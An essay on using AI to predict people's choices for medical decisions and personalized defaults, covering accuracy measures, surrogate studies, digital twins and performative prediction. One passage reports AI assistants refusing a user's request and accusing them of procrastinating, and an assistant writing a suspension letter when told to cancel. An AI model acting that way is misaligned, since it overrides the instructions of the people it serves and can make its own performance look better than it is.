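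Of the 26 surrogates, 24 said that the surrogate should decide whether to use the predictor. Patients seem to disagree. Earlier research found that most care more about an accurate prediction than about sparing their families stress, and Howard and colleagues infer that most would want an accurate predictor used even if their surrogate preferred another method. They suggest that advance directives could let patients record how they want others to decide for them, including whether to use a predictor. This would meet Mainz's objection for patients who did so.

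The interviewees were a small group of city residents whom clinicians had referred, and they were discussing a tool that nobody had used yet. Bravo and Bernier reviewed 65 publications in *Ethical Issues in the Potential Use of Predictors of Patient Preferences* and supported developing predictors, as long as they support human decisions and don't replace them. They also called for research into whether the public would accept such tools. But even overwhelming support in a survey would not amount to Ben's permission. If 80 percent of people like him would let the system predict their choices, he probably would too, but that is itself a prediction about him.

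### Turning the prediction into a draft

One way to get permission is to show people the prediction while they can still correct it. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposal, which they trace to Ballantyne and Style among others, to use a P4 when people are planning their future care. The P4 would predict a person's treatment preferences, and she would accept or change them. Funer and Hempeler also describe a tool for decisions about resuscitation, in which patients decide for themselves after seeing what percentage of people like them would want doctors to try to restart their heart if the chance of leaving the hospital alive were above, say, 30 percent.

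A draft and a personalized default can contain the same prediction and differ only in what happens if the person does nothing. If Ana ignores the draft, nobody operates on her, but if she ignores the default, the operation goes ahead. Confirming the draft takes her a minute, and her confirmation is her own decision, which Annoni says a predicted preference can never be.

People sign things they haven't read, though, and someone with no settled view may accept a draft mainly because it is in front of her. Funer and Hempeler warn that AI systems that help with advance directives may push people toward certain wording, oversimplify difficult trade-offs or make up facts that patients and doctors then rely on. It would help if the person had to answer a few of the questions herself before seeing the system's predictions.

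Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, in *Beyond presumed autonomy*, propose a living will in which people approve the predictor as well as its answers. A person would consent to the use of a P4 while she is still able to decide, then check that the living will fits her values and keeps up with them as they change. If she later lost the ability to decide, it could guide her doctors as her condition developed. They think it would probably be wrong to hand a patient's autonomy over to a P4 completely and without checks, which they call AI paternalism. Funer and Hempeler report that some writers had earlier proposed something close to this. An "autonomy algorithm", trained on medical records and social media activity, would make decisions for patients who have no legal surrogate and had never agreed to its use.

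Approving a predictor has an advantage over approving a list of answers, because a predictor can answer questions that nobody foresaw. Most people never write an advance directive, and those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* But the person approves the predictor without having seen its answers to those unforeseen questions. Suppose Ana tests one on twenty imagined illnesses and agrees with it every time. A predictor that is wrong 14 percent of the time would pass that test about once in twenty tries. And because all her tests were about illness, her approval is little evidence that the predictor would be right about enhancement.

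### Asking Ben whether to ask him

Suppose the system needs Ben's permission before it acts on a prediction about him. If it correctly predicts that he would give permission and would find the question tedious, may it skip the question?

If the system may predict whether Ben would agree to be predicted, the middle position becomes the view it was meant to replace. The system would be acting on a prediction about permission, and even if it were right every time, Ben would have permitted nothing. Similarly, a bank may know that a customer would sign for a loan, and that he would gladly let the bank sign for him, but it still doesn't have his signature. Requiring Ben's permission for this further prediction leads to the same endless regress as predicting who wants to be asked.

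If the system needs Ben's agreement before it predicts his choices, it has to ask him something at least once. This will bother people who don't want any questions, which is why Sunstein sees some paternalism even in simplified active choosing. But the burden is small, because the system can ask without making Ben answer, and one answer can cover many decisions. If he faces 2,000 one-minute decisions a year that the system could make for him, making them all himself would take about 33 hours. Spending twenty minutes choosing which kinds to delegate could save him most of that time.

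Letting the system predict permission too might stop the regress. This is reasonable for toothpaste, where a mistake about either Ana's permission or her choice would do her very little harm. But when a choice is serious, so is the question of who may predict it, even if someone might think the permission matters less than the choice. If the system wrongly predicts that Ana has delegated her decision about enhancement, surgeons will alter her mind based on a prediction she never allowed.

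The system also needs a rule for people who ignore the question. Sunstein accepts that even active choice needs a default for those who refuse to choose. If the system sets that default by predicting what Ben would have answered, the regress starts again. An impersonal default avoids this by treating everyone who hasn't answered as not having agreed. Someone still picked that rule for Ben, but without predicting anything about him, and he can give his permission at any time.

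A drawback of this rule is that many people will never answer. A study that Funer and Hempeler cite found that only about one in three American adults had completed any kind of advance directive. Marchegiani expects similar practical difficulties if patients have to opt in to each source of data that a predictor uses. Some people who would have loved a better memory will go without one because they never replied. That would be a serious objection to requiring permission in a hospital, but it is less serious for enhancement, because the system can ask again next month.

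Under this rule, Ben keeps the mind he has whether or not anyone predicts his choice. The system needs his permission only to withhold the offer because it predicts he would refuse. A manager can tell her assistant to throw away invitations to conferences she wouldn't attend. If he starts doing it without being told, she may be annoyed when she finds out, even if he threw away only the ones she would have declined. Ben could reasonably give the system broad permission to screen offers, especially if it kept a list of the ones it turned away.

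### What the agreement would have to cover

Suppose that when Ana was 25, the system asked to make her health decisions by predicting what she would choose, and she tapped "yes". Now she is 40, and it books her for enhancement. Her agreement doesn't cover this, because enhancement by definition goes beyond what health requires.

Broader wording wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If you ask a neighbor to look after your house and deal with anything that comes up, you haven't authorized him to sell it, even if he gets a good offer. Likewise, if Ana agreed to let the system make "all my decisions" before she had heard of enhancement, she can hardly have meant to include it.

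Some decisions may be too central to a person's life to delegate. Sunstein suggests that these might include religious convictions and the choice of a spouse, though he finds it hard to say what else belongs on the list. Changing how one thinks is a plausible candidate. This limit may still allow a lot of help, because people can get help with a decision and still make it themselves. Someone whose parents find her a husband can still refuse him. Similarly, the system could do all the research on enhancement and leave only the final decision to Ana.

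Her agreement is also fifteen years old. How often she should renew it depends on how quickly her views might change and how much harm an outdated answer could do. Her permission to have printer settings chosen for her need never expire. But if the choice is about altering her mind, relying on last year's answer would be hard to justify when she could give a new one in a minute.

The agreement also has to specify what the system should predict. If Ana says "decide as I would", she might mean the choice she would make now or the choice she would make if she were informed. Howard and colleagues raise a similar issue in medicine, encouraging patients to discuss with their surrogates whether to follow the patient's likely choice, the patient's best interests or the surrogate's own preferences. If Ana has authorized only a forecast of what she would say, the system can't book a procedure she would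 refuse today just because it thinks she is misinformed. It would have to give her the facts and see whether she changed her mind.

An agreement that clearly covered enhancement would therefore have to be recent, mention enhancement by name, explain what it does and specify what the system should predict. By the time Ana had read all that, she could have said yes or no to the procedure herself, so delegating this decision would save her almost no time.

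She might still have other reasons to delegate it, such as finding the choice upsetting or thinking that the system knows her settled views better than she does on a bad day. If she understands what the procedure does and knows that the system may book it, she has accepted both possible outcomes, like someone who agrees to let a coin toss decide. Making her choose because choosing would be good for her would then be the kind of paternalism Sunstein describes.

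## How well individual choices can be predicted

Before Ana lets a system predict her choices, she would want to know how often its predictions are right. Under the cost model, a serious decision requires an accuracy of about 94 percent or more. Researchers have reported accuracies from below 50 percent to above 95 percent. Some of the highest figures would be of little use to Ana, because a system can score well without any information about her.

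### Three ways to score a prediction

The simplest measure is raw accuracy, the share of predictions that match what people choose. Suppose that of 1,000 people, 100 would accept an enhancement and 900 would refuse. A system that predicts refusal for everyone would be 90 percent accurate, although it can't distinguish the people who would accept from those who would refuse.

Now suppose another system studies everyone's records and picks out 40 people as likely to accept. Thirty of them would, and ten would not.

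| | Would accept | Would refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System books the procedure | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| System leaves them alone | 70 | 890 | 960 |

This system predicts correctly for 920 of the 1,000 people, so its accuracy is 92 percent. But it fails to book the procedure for 70 of the 100 people who wanted it, and it books 10 people who would refuse. Its predictions are correct for about 99 percent of the refusers but only 30 percent of the acceptors. If it books the procedure for Ana, the chance that she would have said yes is 75 percent, well short of 94 percent. If it doesn't book the procedure for Ben, the chance that he would have refused is about 93 percent.

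A fairer measure compares accuracy with the base rate, which is how common each answer is. Always guessing the most common answer is 90 percent accurate here, so the most a system can add is 10 points. The second system adds 2, a fifth of the possible improvement. Without this comparison, a designer could pass almost any accuracy test by choosing a question on which most people agree. If only 50 of the 1,000 would accept, a system that set everyone's default to declining would be 95 percent accurate and would pass the 94 percent threshold without distinguishing one person from another.

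The remaining measure allows for people's inconsistency. If Ana answers a questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, and gives the same answer to 80 percent of the questions, it seems unreasonable to expect a system to match her first answers every time. Researchers therefore often divide a system's accuracy by the person's consistency. A system that is right 68 percent of the time then scores 85 percent (68 divided by 80). The correction is reasonable, but it raises every score, including those of methods that ignore the person. If always guessing the most common answer is right 60 percent of the time, it scores 75 percent after the correction.

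### How well relatives predict

To test surrogates, researchers usually ask a patient which treatments they would want in an imagined illness, and separately ask a relative or friend to guess the patient's answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* summarizes 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates guessed correctly about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than those the law would have appointed, and doctors did worse than either.

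Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't seem to help surrogates predict them, though this finding is less certain. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review of scenarios in which the patient's mind is impaired, includes two studies from the 1990s in which surrogates did better after such discussions. Across the review's studies, agreement between surrogates and patients ranged from 33 to 100 percent, with a median of 71.

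*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made* also tested a rule that ignores who the patient is. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if the treatment gives them at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise they don't. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their usual 68 percent. On average, then, surrogates who knew the patient were no more accurate than a rule based on what most Americans want. The surrogates may still have recognized some unusual patients but lost that advantage through mistakes about ordinary ones.

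Predictions can be right about almost everyone and still miss most of the people who choose differently. For *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department and the person who had come with each of them. The patients imagined having a stroke and said whether they would want a drug that dissolves blood clots, and their companions answered the same question for them. The pairs agreed 96 percent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. The companions identified only one of the five patients who refused it.

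Bryant and colleagues also calculated kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and in this study it was 0.18. They warn that kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and another statistic they used showed close to perfect agreement. Five refusers are also too few to show how often relatives fail to predict a refusal. Still, four of the five would have received a drug they had turned down, which the 96 percent agreement rate does not show.

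The companions were poor judges of their own reliability. When the question was whether to join a clinical trial that shifts patients toward whichever treatment is doing better, agreement fell to 49 percent, about the same as a coin toss, but their average certainty fell only from 8.4 to 7.5 out of 10. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) found something similar among 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over whose spouse or live-in partner was in the same survey. More than 80 percent thought they knew their partner's wishes for the end of life rather well or very well, but the share who were right ranged from 35 to 81 percent depending on the question. Those who felt sure were right more often than those who did not.

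### A working treatment predictor

Starke and Jox, two critics of the personalized patient preference predictor (P4), thought it overly optimistic to expect that language models would soon be reliable enough to predict patients' preferences. Earp and colleagues note with some irony that the two then helped build a P4-like prototype.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models, trained on survey data from 1,811 Swiss people, that predict whether a person would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that hospital records would probably contain, and a third added more detail about the person's preferences. The team trained each model on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the rest, rotating until everyone had been in a test group. The best accuracy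 was 70.6 percent, and all three models predicted more accurately than the people's own partners did.

This accuracy is less impressive when compared with the base rate. In Meier and colleagues' sample, which comes from the same Swiss survey, 63.3 percent wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among the 1,811, always guessing "yes" would have been right about 63 percent of the time, and the best model avoided only about a fifth of the errors that guess would have made. That could still help a hospital, where the alternative is often to ask a distressed partner, who predicts less accurately, but it gives Ana little reason to let such a model decide for her.

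Nobody has yet shown how these tools perform on real patients. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted one 18 years after they were first proposed. They attribute this to designers treating a predictor as a substitute for an advance directive and ignoring how quickly, and with whom, doctors have to make the decision. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are likely to lose the capacity to make decisions soon, and comparing predictions with what those people say shortly before they lose it and, if they recover, afterwards.

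### Digital twins

Much of the newest evidence concerns "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. The best results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study since revised using a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The researchers then gave the model information about each person, except the answers it had to predict, and told it to answer as that person would.

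The table shows how often each method matched people's answers to 150 of the survey's core questions. The last column shows how much of the gap each method closed between always guessing the most common answer and matching people as well as they matched themselves.

| Method | Raw accuracy | Accuracy divided by people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
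| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| A different model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

An earlier version of this study became famous for a figure of 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the model's accuracy as a fraction of people's own consistency, not its raw accuracy, and that a model given only demographic facts scored about 70 percent on the same scale. The two measures are easy to confuse. Earp and colleagues cite the study as showing an accuracy of about 85 percent that approaches people's own consistency, and Marchegiani says the simulations were right 84 percent of the time. In the revised study, the model given the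 interview was right about 69 percent of the time.

Marchegiani also argues that the study is little evidence of how well a P4 would work, because the researchers put the interview in the model's prompt, whereas a P4 relies on fine-tuning, which she expects to do worse. Park and colleagues' best score did come from a fine-tuned model, but they fine-tuned it on other people's answers to the same questions it had to predict. That is closer to Porat and Strahilevitz's use of guinea pigs than to training a model on one patient's emails, so the result doesn't resolve Marchegiani's doubt.

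Even so, the gain over demographic facts is substantial, and a model can evidently learn a good deal about someone's views on politics, religion and family from a two-hour conversation. The interview did not help to predict what people did with money. Participants played five games for real stakes, in which they decided, for example, how much to give to another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.27 with only demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and surveys. Guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated players' choices were also closer than real people's to those that would earn the most. Park and colleagues suspect that interviews reveal the values people profess but not how they act on them when something is at stake. If so,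 the weakness matters for Ana, since accepting enhancement is an act with consequences.

Another large test was much less encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used twins that had each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and economic preferences. An earlier study had tested these twins on answers it had held back, and reported that they matched people's answers 88 percent as accurately as people matched their own when asked again. Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job, and asked their twins the same questions.

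Each answer's score depended on its distance from the person's own answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins, which were given 500 of the person's answers, therefore scored only 0.014 higher than the model given no information.

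Peng and colleagues also measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same. The average correlation was 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for a model with demographic facts. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues confirmed that a model given only demographic facts mostly gives generic answers. For one group of participants, its answers matched those of a model that knew nothing about the person 75 percent of the time, and matched the person's own answers 61 percent of the time. When the model was given interviews and surveys, it matched the person 73 percent of the time and the model that knew nothing about her 64 percent. The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Park and colleagues estimate that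 participants stated the answer to about one question in ten during their interviews, and gave grounds for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about a wider mix of subjects, including luxury goods and hiring algorithms, for which a personality test is much less informative. Questions about enhancement seem more like those Peng and colleagues asked.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from text they had written, and looked separately at people with unusually high or low scores. A model can keep its average error small by predicting scores near the middle for everyone, and many of the models did roughly that. Only certain models showed clear signs of distinguishing between individuals, and only on certain traits.

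### People with unusual preferences

A system designed to maximize accuracy will choose common options more often than people would themselves. Suppose a woman orders steak on seven nights out of ten and fish on the other three, with no pattern that anyone can detect. A system that orders steak every night is right 70 percent of the time, but she never eats fish. If it ordered fish on three random nights out of ten, she would get the variety she likes, but the system would be right only 58 percent of the time. The same thing happens across a population. In the example of the 1,000 people, 10 percent would accept enhancement, but the system books it for only 4 percent.

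Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, studied what happens when language models choose on people's behalf. For each of 1,000 American Facebook users, they repeatedly asked a model to pick between two pages the user already followed. The model ran both as a generic agent, with no information about the user, and as a personalized agent, with the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. Both agents picked more popular pages than random selection from the same pairs would have. The effect was small, and less than half as large for the personalized agent, but the personalized agent's picks covered a narrower range of topics.

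In a second experiment, 348 people picked 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, books or podcasts, and agents then chose for them from the same lists. The generic agent's choices were much more popular than people's own. The personalized agent's choices were more unusual than people's own, which doesn't fit the simple claim that AI makes everyone's tastes alike. The personalized choices were again narrower when measured by how similar the items' descriptions were, but not when measured by their spread across categories.

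The result that matters most for personalized defaults is that people with unusual taste were generally no more likely than others to have an agent that chose unusual things. Agents might pick obscure films for people who love blockbusters, and the reverse, and the choices would still look varied on average. Agents reflected these differences much better if they had seen what the person had picked from the same list, particularly when the agent made all its choices at once. But nobody has a record of Ana's past enhancements to show an agent.

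Personalized defaults can therefore work well for most people and badly for a minority whose preferences don't show in their records. Those people have to notice the mistake and opt out, while everyone else doesn't have to do anything. Asking spreads the effort more evenly, because someone with unusual tastes can answer as quickly as anyone else. If Ben belongs to a group that almost always refuses enhancement but would accept it himself, asking him would reveal this in a minute. A system that is right about 99 percent of his group could permanently give him the wrong default and still be rated highly accurate.

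### What a superintelligence would change

A system can be wrong about Ana because it lacks information, because it reasons badly from the information it has, or because she has no steady preference to predict. Park and colleagues' results suggest that, so far, information has mattered more than the choice of model. Giving Claude Opus 5.5 interviews and surveys instead of demographic facts raised its accuracy by 12.4 points. With the same interviews and surveys, it was 3.8 points more accurate than Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. Training the open model on other participants' answers raised its accuracy by 6.2 points.

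A superintelligence could presumably improve both, but more of the same information might not help much. When Park and colleagues deleted 80 percent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. To predict choices about enhancement, the system would need evidence about enhancement, from volunteers or from Ana. If it talks to Ana, it might as well ask her to decide instead of predicting her choice.

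These studies test only whether a system can predict what people say when asked. A better target would be what people choose when they are well informed. To test predictions of that, researchers would have to explain each decision thoroughly before recording people's answers.

People's inconsistency also limits how well their choices can be predicted, but a system can score higher than people's own consistency, which was 79.5 percent in Park and colleagues' study. Suppose Ana answers yes to a certain yes-or-no question 80 percent of the time, depending on her mood. Any two of her answers match only 68 percent of the time (64 percent both yes, 4 percent both no), but a system that always predicts "yes" is right 80 percent of the time. No system can do better without predicting her mood, however accurately it models her character.

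Perhaps a superintelligence could foresee Ana's moods and correctly predict that she will say yes to enhancement after a good night's sleep and no after a bad one. It would still have to choose which of these conflicting answers to act on. If it booked the procedure for a morning when she had slept well, it would correctly predict that she would say yes, but its choice of morning would have determined her answer.

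Ana's mood would also affect her answer if she were asked directly. But the system could ask her twice, point out that she had given different answers and let her work out which one she meant. Some inconsistency in surveys comes from carelessness, which might largely disappear when a decision is important. Nobody knows how consistent people would be about enhancement.

A superintelligence might also be much better than a worried relative at knowing when it could be wrong, which may be the most useful improvement. Suppose it still can't identify all 100 acceptors among the 1,000 people, but it can find 700 people of whom only 5 would accept. It could then ask only the other 300. This would reach 95 of the acceptors instead of 30, and nobody would have the procedure without agreeing to it. The other 5 could still ask for it if the system publicly announced that the procedure was available.

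## Whether a default makes its own prediction come true

Researchers can measure a predictor's accuracy by asking people what they want and comparing the answers with the predictions. A system that sets defaults only has data on whether people keep them. People keep many defaults they would not have chosen, so a kept default is poor evidence that the prediction was right.

### What a kept default shows

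In the cost model, *a* was the system's accuracy and *s* the stickiness of a wrong default. If everyone with the right default keeps it, the share of all defaults that people keep is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*s*

If the system sets defaults by tossing a coin, *a* is 0.5. With a stickiness of 0.9, people keep 95 percent of its defaults, so its designer could truthfully advertise that 95 percent of customers stayed with the option picked for them. People would keep 100 percent of the defaults from a perfect system and 90 percent from a system that was wrong about everybody.

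A designer who knew the stickiness could calculate the accuracy of the predictions from the share of defaults people keep, but a small error in the stickiness would cause a large error in the calculated accuracy. If people keep 95 percent of defaults, the accuracy is 50 percent when the stickiness is 0.9, 75 percent when it is 0.8, and 37.5 percent when it is 0.92.

Sunstein's suggestion of comparing opt-out rates works better. The opt-out rate is (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*), so if two defaults are equally sticky and one has half the opt-out rate of the other, it is wrong for half as many people. The designer can then tell which default is better, but both could still be bad.

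To measure the system's accuracy, the designer has to ask some people what they want without giving them a default. Out of 10,000 people, the system could pick 500 at random, record its prediction for each, and ask them to choose without showing them the prediction. If 94 percent of these predictions are correct, the system's accuracy for the whole population is probably within about two points of that. The designer can then work out the stickiness from the share of the other 9,500 who keep their defaults. The designer needs to repeat the test from time to time because people change. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) uses a similar baseline for systems that warn of risks, treating their predictions as claims about what would happen if nobody used the system.

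### Learning from its own defaults

The problem gets worse if the system learns from kept defaults as if they were choices. Suppose that out of every 1,000 people of a certain kind, 300 would accept enhancement if asked and 700 would refuse, and that 90 percent of people keep a wrong default. The system has no data yet, so it books the procedure for half of the first 1,000 at random. Among the 500 people it books, the procedure goes ahead for all 150 who would accept and for 315 of the 350 who would refuse. Among the 500 it doesn't book, 150 would accept if asked, but only 15 of them request the procedure. Altogether, 480 people have it.

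The system estimates that 48 percent of such people want enhancement. Since that is less than half, it sets the default to no enhancement for all of the next 1,000. Only 30 of them ask for enhancement, so the system lowers its estimate to 3 percent, and requests from every later group match the new estimate.

If the system had booked 60 percent of the first group instead, 570 people would have had the procedure. It would then have booked everyone in the second group, and 930 of them would have accepted. Although 30 percent of this population wants enhancement, the system can end up estimating 3 percent or 93 percent, depending on what share of the first group it booked.

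The system has to learn from people who had no default, because excluding everyone who did nothing doesn't solve the problem. If the default is not to have the procedure, only people who want it will act, so the remaining records would make it look as if everyone wants it.

Computer scientists call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to have trouble repaying a loan and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to have trouble. Other predictions are made in order to prevent the outcome, as when a hospital predicts that a patient will get worse so that it can treat her in time. A personalized default is more like the bank's case, because setting a person's default to the predicted choice makes the prediction more likely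 to look right.

Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when designers keep retraining a system on the results of its own predictions. The system settles down under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change to it has only a small effect on people's behavior. They call the result performatively stable, meaning no other version would do better on the data the system now produces. Both endpoints in the enhancement example are stable. When everyone's default is to go without the procedure, 97 percent of people do, so predicting that for everybody fits the records well. More retraining changes nothing, which the designer may mistake for a sign that the system is right. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable system can be far less accurate than another system would have been in its place.

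Aiming directly for the greatest accuracy creates a different problem. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate it with a weighted coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that 70 percent of a group would accept enhancement if the system forecast 50 percent, and that each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the actual share by 0.2 points. If the system forecasts 70 percent, 74 percent will accept. After retraining on that result, it will forecast 74 percent, and with further retraining it will soon settle at 75 percent, where the forecast matches the result.

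The system's average squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, would be slightly lower if it forecast 83 percent. That forecast would be too high, since only about 77 percent would accept. But a group in which 77 percent accept is easier to predict than one in which 75 percent do, and this reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. Training a system to minimize its errors can therefore train it to push people toward the answer it already expects.

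### How tastes narrow

The same kind of feedback can distort the record of one person's tastes. For example, a system might order steak every night for the woman who wants steak on seven nights out of ten and fish on the other three. If she changes the order on only a tenth of the nights when she would prefer fish, her record will show fish on 3 percent of nights. A system that learns from this record will predict steak with more confidence than before.

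At first, the record is wrong. She still wants fish as often as before, and asking her on a few random evenings would show this. After some years of steak, however, she may lose her taste for fish. The record would then be accurate, and asking her would confirm it. Someone could discover the system's effect only by comparing her with similar people who had kept choosing their own dinners. Perdomo and colleagues list recommendations that shape people's preferences among their examples of performative prediction.

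Supporters of personalized AI recognize this danger. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that a model trained on everyone's average preferences suits hardly anyone. She accepts that personal models could trap people in filter bubbles, where they see only what matches their existing views, or fix their values in place. She thinks designers can manage these risks with safety limits that apply to everyone. She also wants the models to keep adapting as people change, but this helps only if the changes show up in the data. If a woman always receives steak, the data may never show that she would now enjoy fish.

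In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) found that telling the system what you want now doesn't always correct an outdated profile. Yang collected public reports of AI assistants resisting new requests because of earlier conversations. In one, a user asked for one last image prompt, and the assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, accused the user of procrastinating and refused to help.

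Yang then ran an experiment in which 360 participants all had the same history with an assistant and the same current instruction to cancel something. When one version of the assistant openly resisted, fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent did what the instruction required. Another version wrote a letter that asked only for a suspension. About as many people as usual sent a letter, and 75 percent sent the one the assistant had written.

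Eleven of the people who sent the suspension letter said at the end that they still wanted to cancel, so a count of sent letters would have made the assistant look more successful than it was. The others may have changed their minds, or may not have cared much about an instruction from the experiment. People with a real reason to cancel might have read the letter more carefully.

### People who follow and people who resist

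The formula for kept defaults assumes that each person has a right default, which the system either picks or doesn't. But for some people, which default is right depends on which one the system picks.

Suppose Ana firmly wants enhancement and Ben firmly doesn't, and both would change a default that was wrong for them. Clara has no strong view. She would go along with a booking but would never ask for the procedure herself. Dom hates having others decide what he wants. He would cancel a booking, but if the system assumed he wasn't interested and didn't book the procedure, he would demand it.

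| Person | If the system books the procedure | If the system leaves them alone | Prediction that comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Has it | Asks for it and has it | That she will have it |
| Ben | Cancels it | Goes without | That he will go without |
| Clara | Has it | Goes without | Whichever one the system acts on |
| Dom | Cancels it | Asks for it and has it | Neither, if the system acts on it |

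If the system books Clara's procedure because it predicts that she will have it, the prediction will be correct. The opposite prediction would also have been correct if the system had set her default to match it, so accuracy can't justify either default.

Setting Dom's default to the choice he is predicted to make makes the prediction false. But a system that could predict this reaction could still control the outcome, by leaving him alone to get him enhanced or booking the procedure to prevent it. Dom would feel that he had made up his own mind, but the system would have determined his choice as surely as it determined Clara's.

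The size of a default effect shows roughly how many people are followers, like Clara. People like Ana and Ben end up with the same thing under either default, so the effect equals the share of followers minus the share of resisters. By that measure, at least 60 in 100 employees near the age cut-off in Goda and Manchester's pension study were followers, compared with at least 11 in 100 people in the organ-donor replication. In the two datasets where Jachimowicz and colleagues found that the default backfired, resisters must have outnumbered followers, unless the result was due to chance.

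Some of these followers would give a firm answer if asked but never get round to changing the default, and for them the system's prediction is right or wrong. Clara has no firm answer to give, so her default needs some other justification. Enhancement might fit her deepest commitments, or benefit her so much that her lack of interest hardly matters. Leaving her alone, however, keeps both options open, since she could have the procedure later but might not be able to undo it.

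Expressing predictions as probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always make calibrated forecasts, even when they influence what people do. For example, when the system gives people a 70 percent chance of accepting, about 70 percent of them accept. But he also shows that calibrated forecasts can be useless for telling who will accept.

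Suppose there are 1,000 people like Clara, and each one's chance of accepting equals whatever the system forecasts for her. If it forecasts 50 percent for everyone, about 500 will accept, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't identify which 500. If it forecasts 100 percent, everyone will accept, and if it forecasts 0 percent, nobody will. A designer who cared only about accuracy would choose 100 or 0 percent, because those forecasts are never wrong, but would have no reason to prefer either. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) rightly notes that when predictions determine how people are treated, accuracy "can be a paradoxical notion".

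### Preferences that people form while choosing

Clara's situation is a simple example of what psychologists call constructed preferences. People have ready answers to some questions, but they work out their answers to others when they have to choose. Those answers can depend on the wording, the other options and what comes to mind, and a default can influence them too. If Clara works out her view of enhancement only after learning that the system has booked it, she had no earlier view for the system to predict.

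The same doubt arises about substituted judgment in medicine, where others try to decide as an unconscious patient would have. That leaves open who would have asked her, and how. A doctor might have begun by telling S, the 26-year-old in a persistent vegetative state, what a feeding tube can do, or how few patients like her recover. Her husband might have been in the room, or her parents. If she would have said yes in some of these conversations and no in others, there may be no single fact about what she would have decided. A program's estimate that she had a 65 percent chance of wanting the tube might then describe only how her answer would vary between conversations.

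This doubt applies to some people more than others. A devout Jehovah's Witness will refuse a blood transfusion however the doctor puts the question. So a person has a definite choice to predict only if she would give the same answer under any fair way of asking. A good predictor would sometimes report that a person's answer depends on how she is asked, and a superintelligence might be good at recognizing such cases. It would then have no basis for using prediction to set that person's default.

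Aiming at informed choice doesn't avoid the difficulty, because someone has to explain the facts in some order. A person who hears about sharper memory first may reach a different conclusion from one who hears about the risks first. Enhancement takes longer to explain than a ring tone, so the explanation has more opportunity to influence the choice.

In the original example, the system correctly predicts that Ana would accept. If she would accept however it asked, the prediction gives us information about her. If she is more like Clara, the prediction may be correct only because the system booked the procedure.

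### Telling people what they will choose

So far, the system has acted on its predictions without telling people what they are. If it tells Ana that it booked the procedure because it predicted she would say yes, she can react to the prediction as well as to the booking.

The Scottish neuroscientist Donald MacKay, in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, imagined an observer who knows everything about your brain and tries to predict whether you will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. If he keeps the prediction to himself, it may be right. But if he shows it to you, reading it changes your brain, so the prediction is based on a state your brain is no longer in. He could revise the prediction to allow for this change, but reading the new one would change your brain again, and so on forever. MacKay concluded that telling you what you will choose only invites you to choose.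 A sneeze is different, because once it is far enough along, hearing a prediction can't help you stop it.

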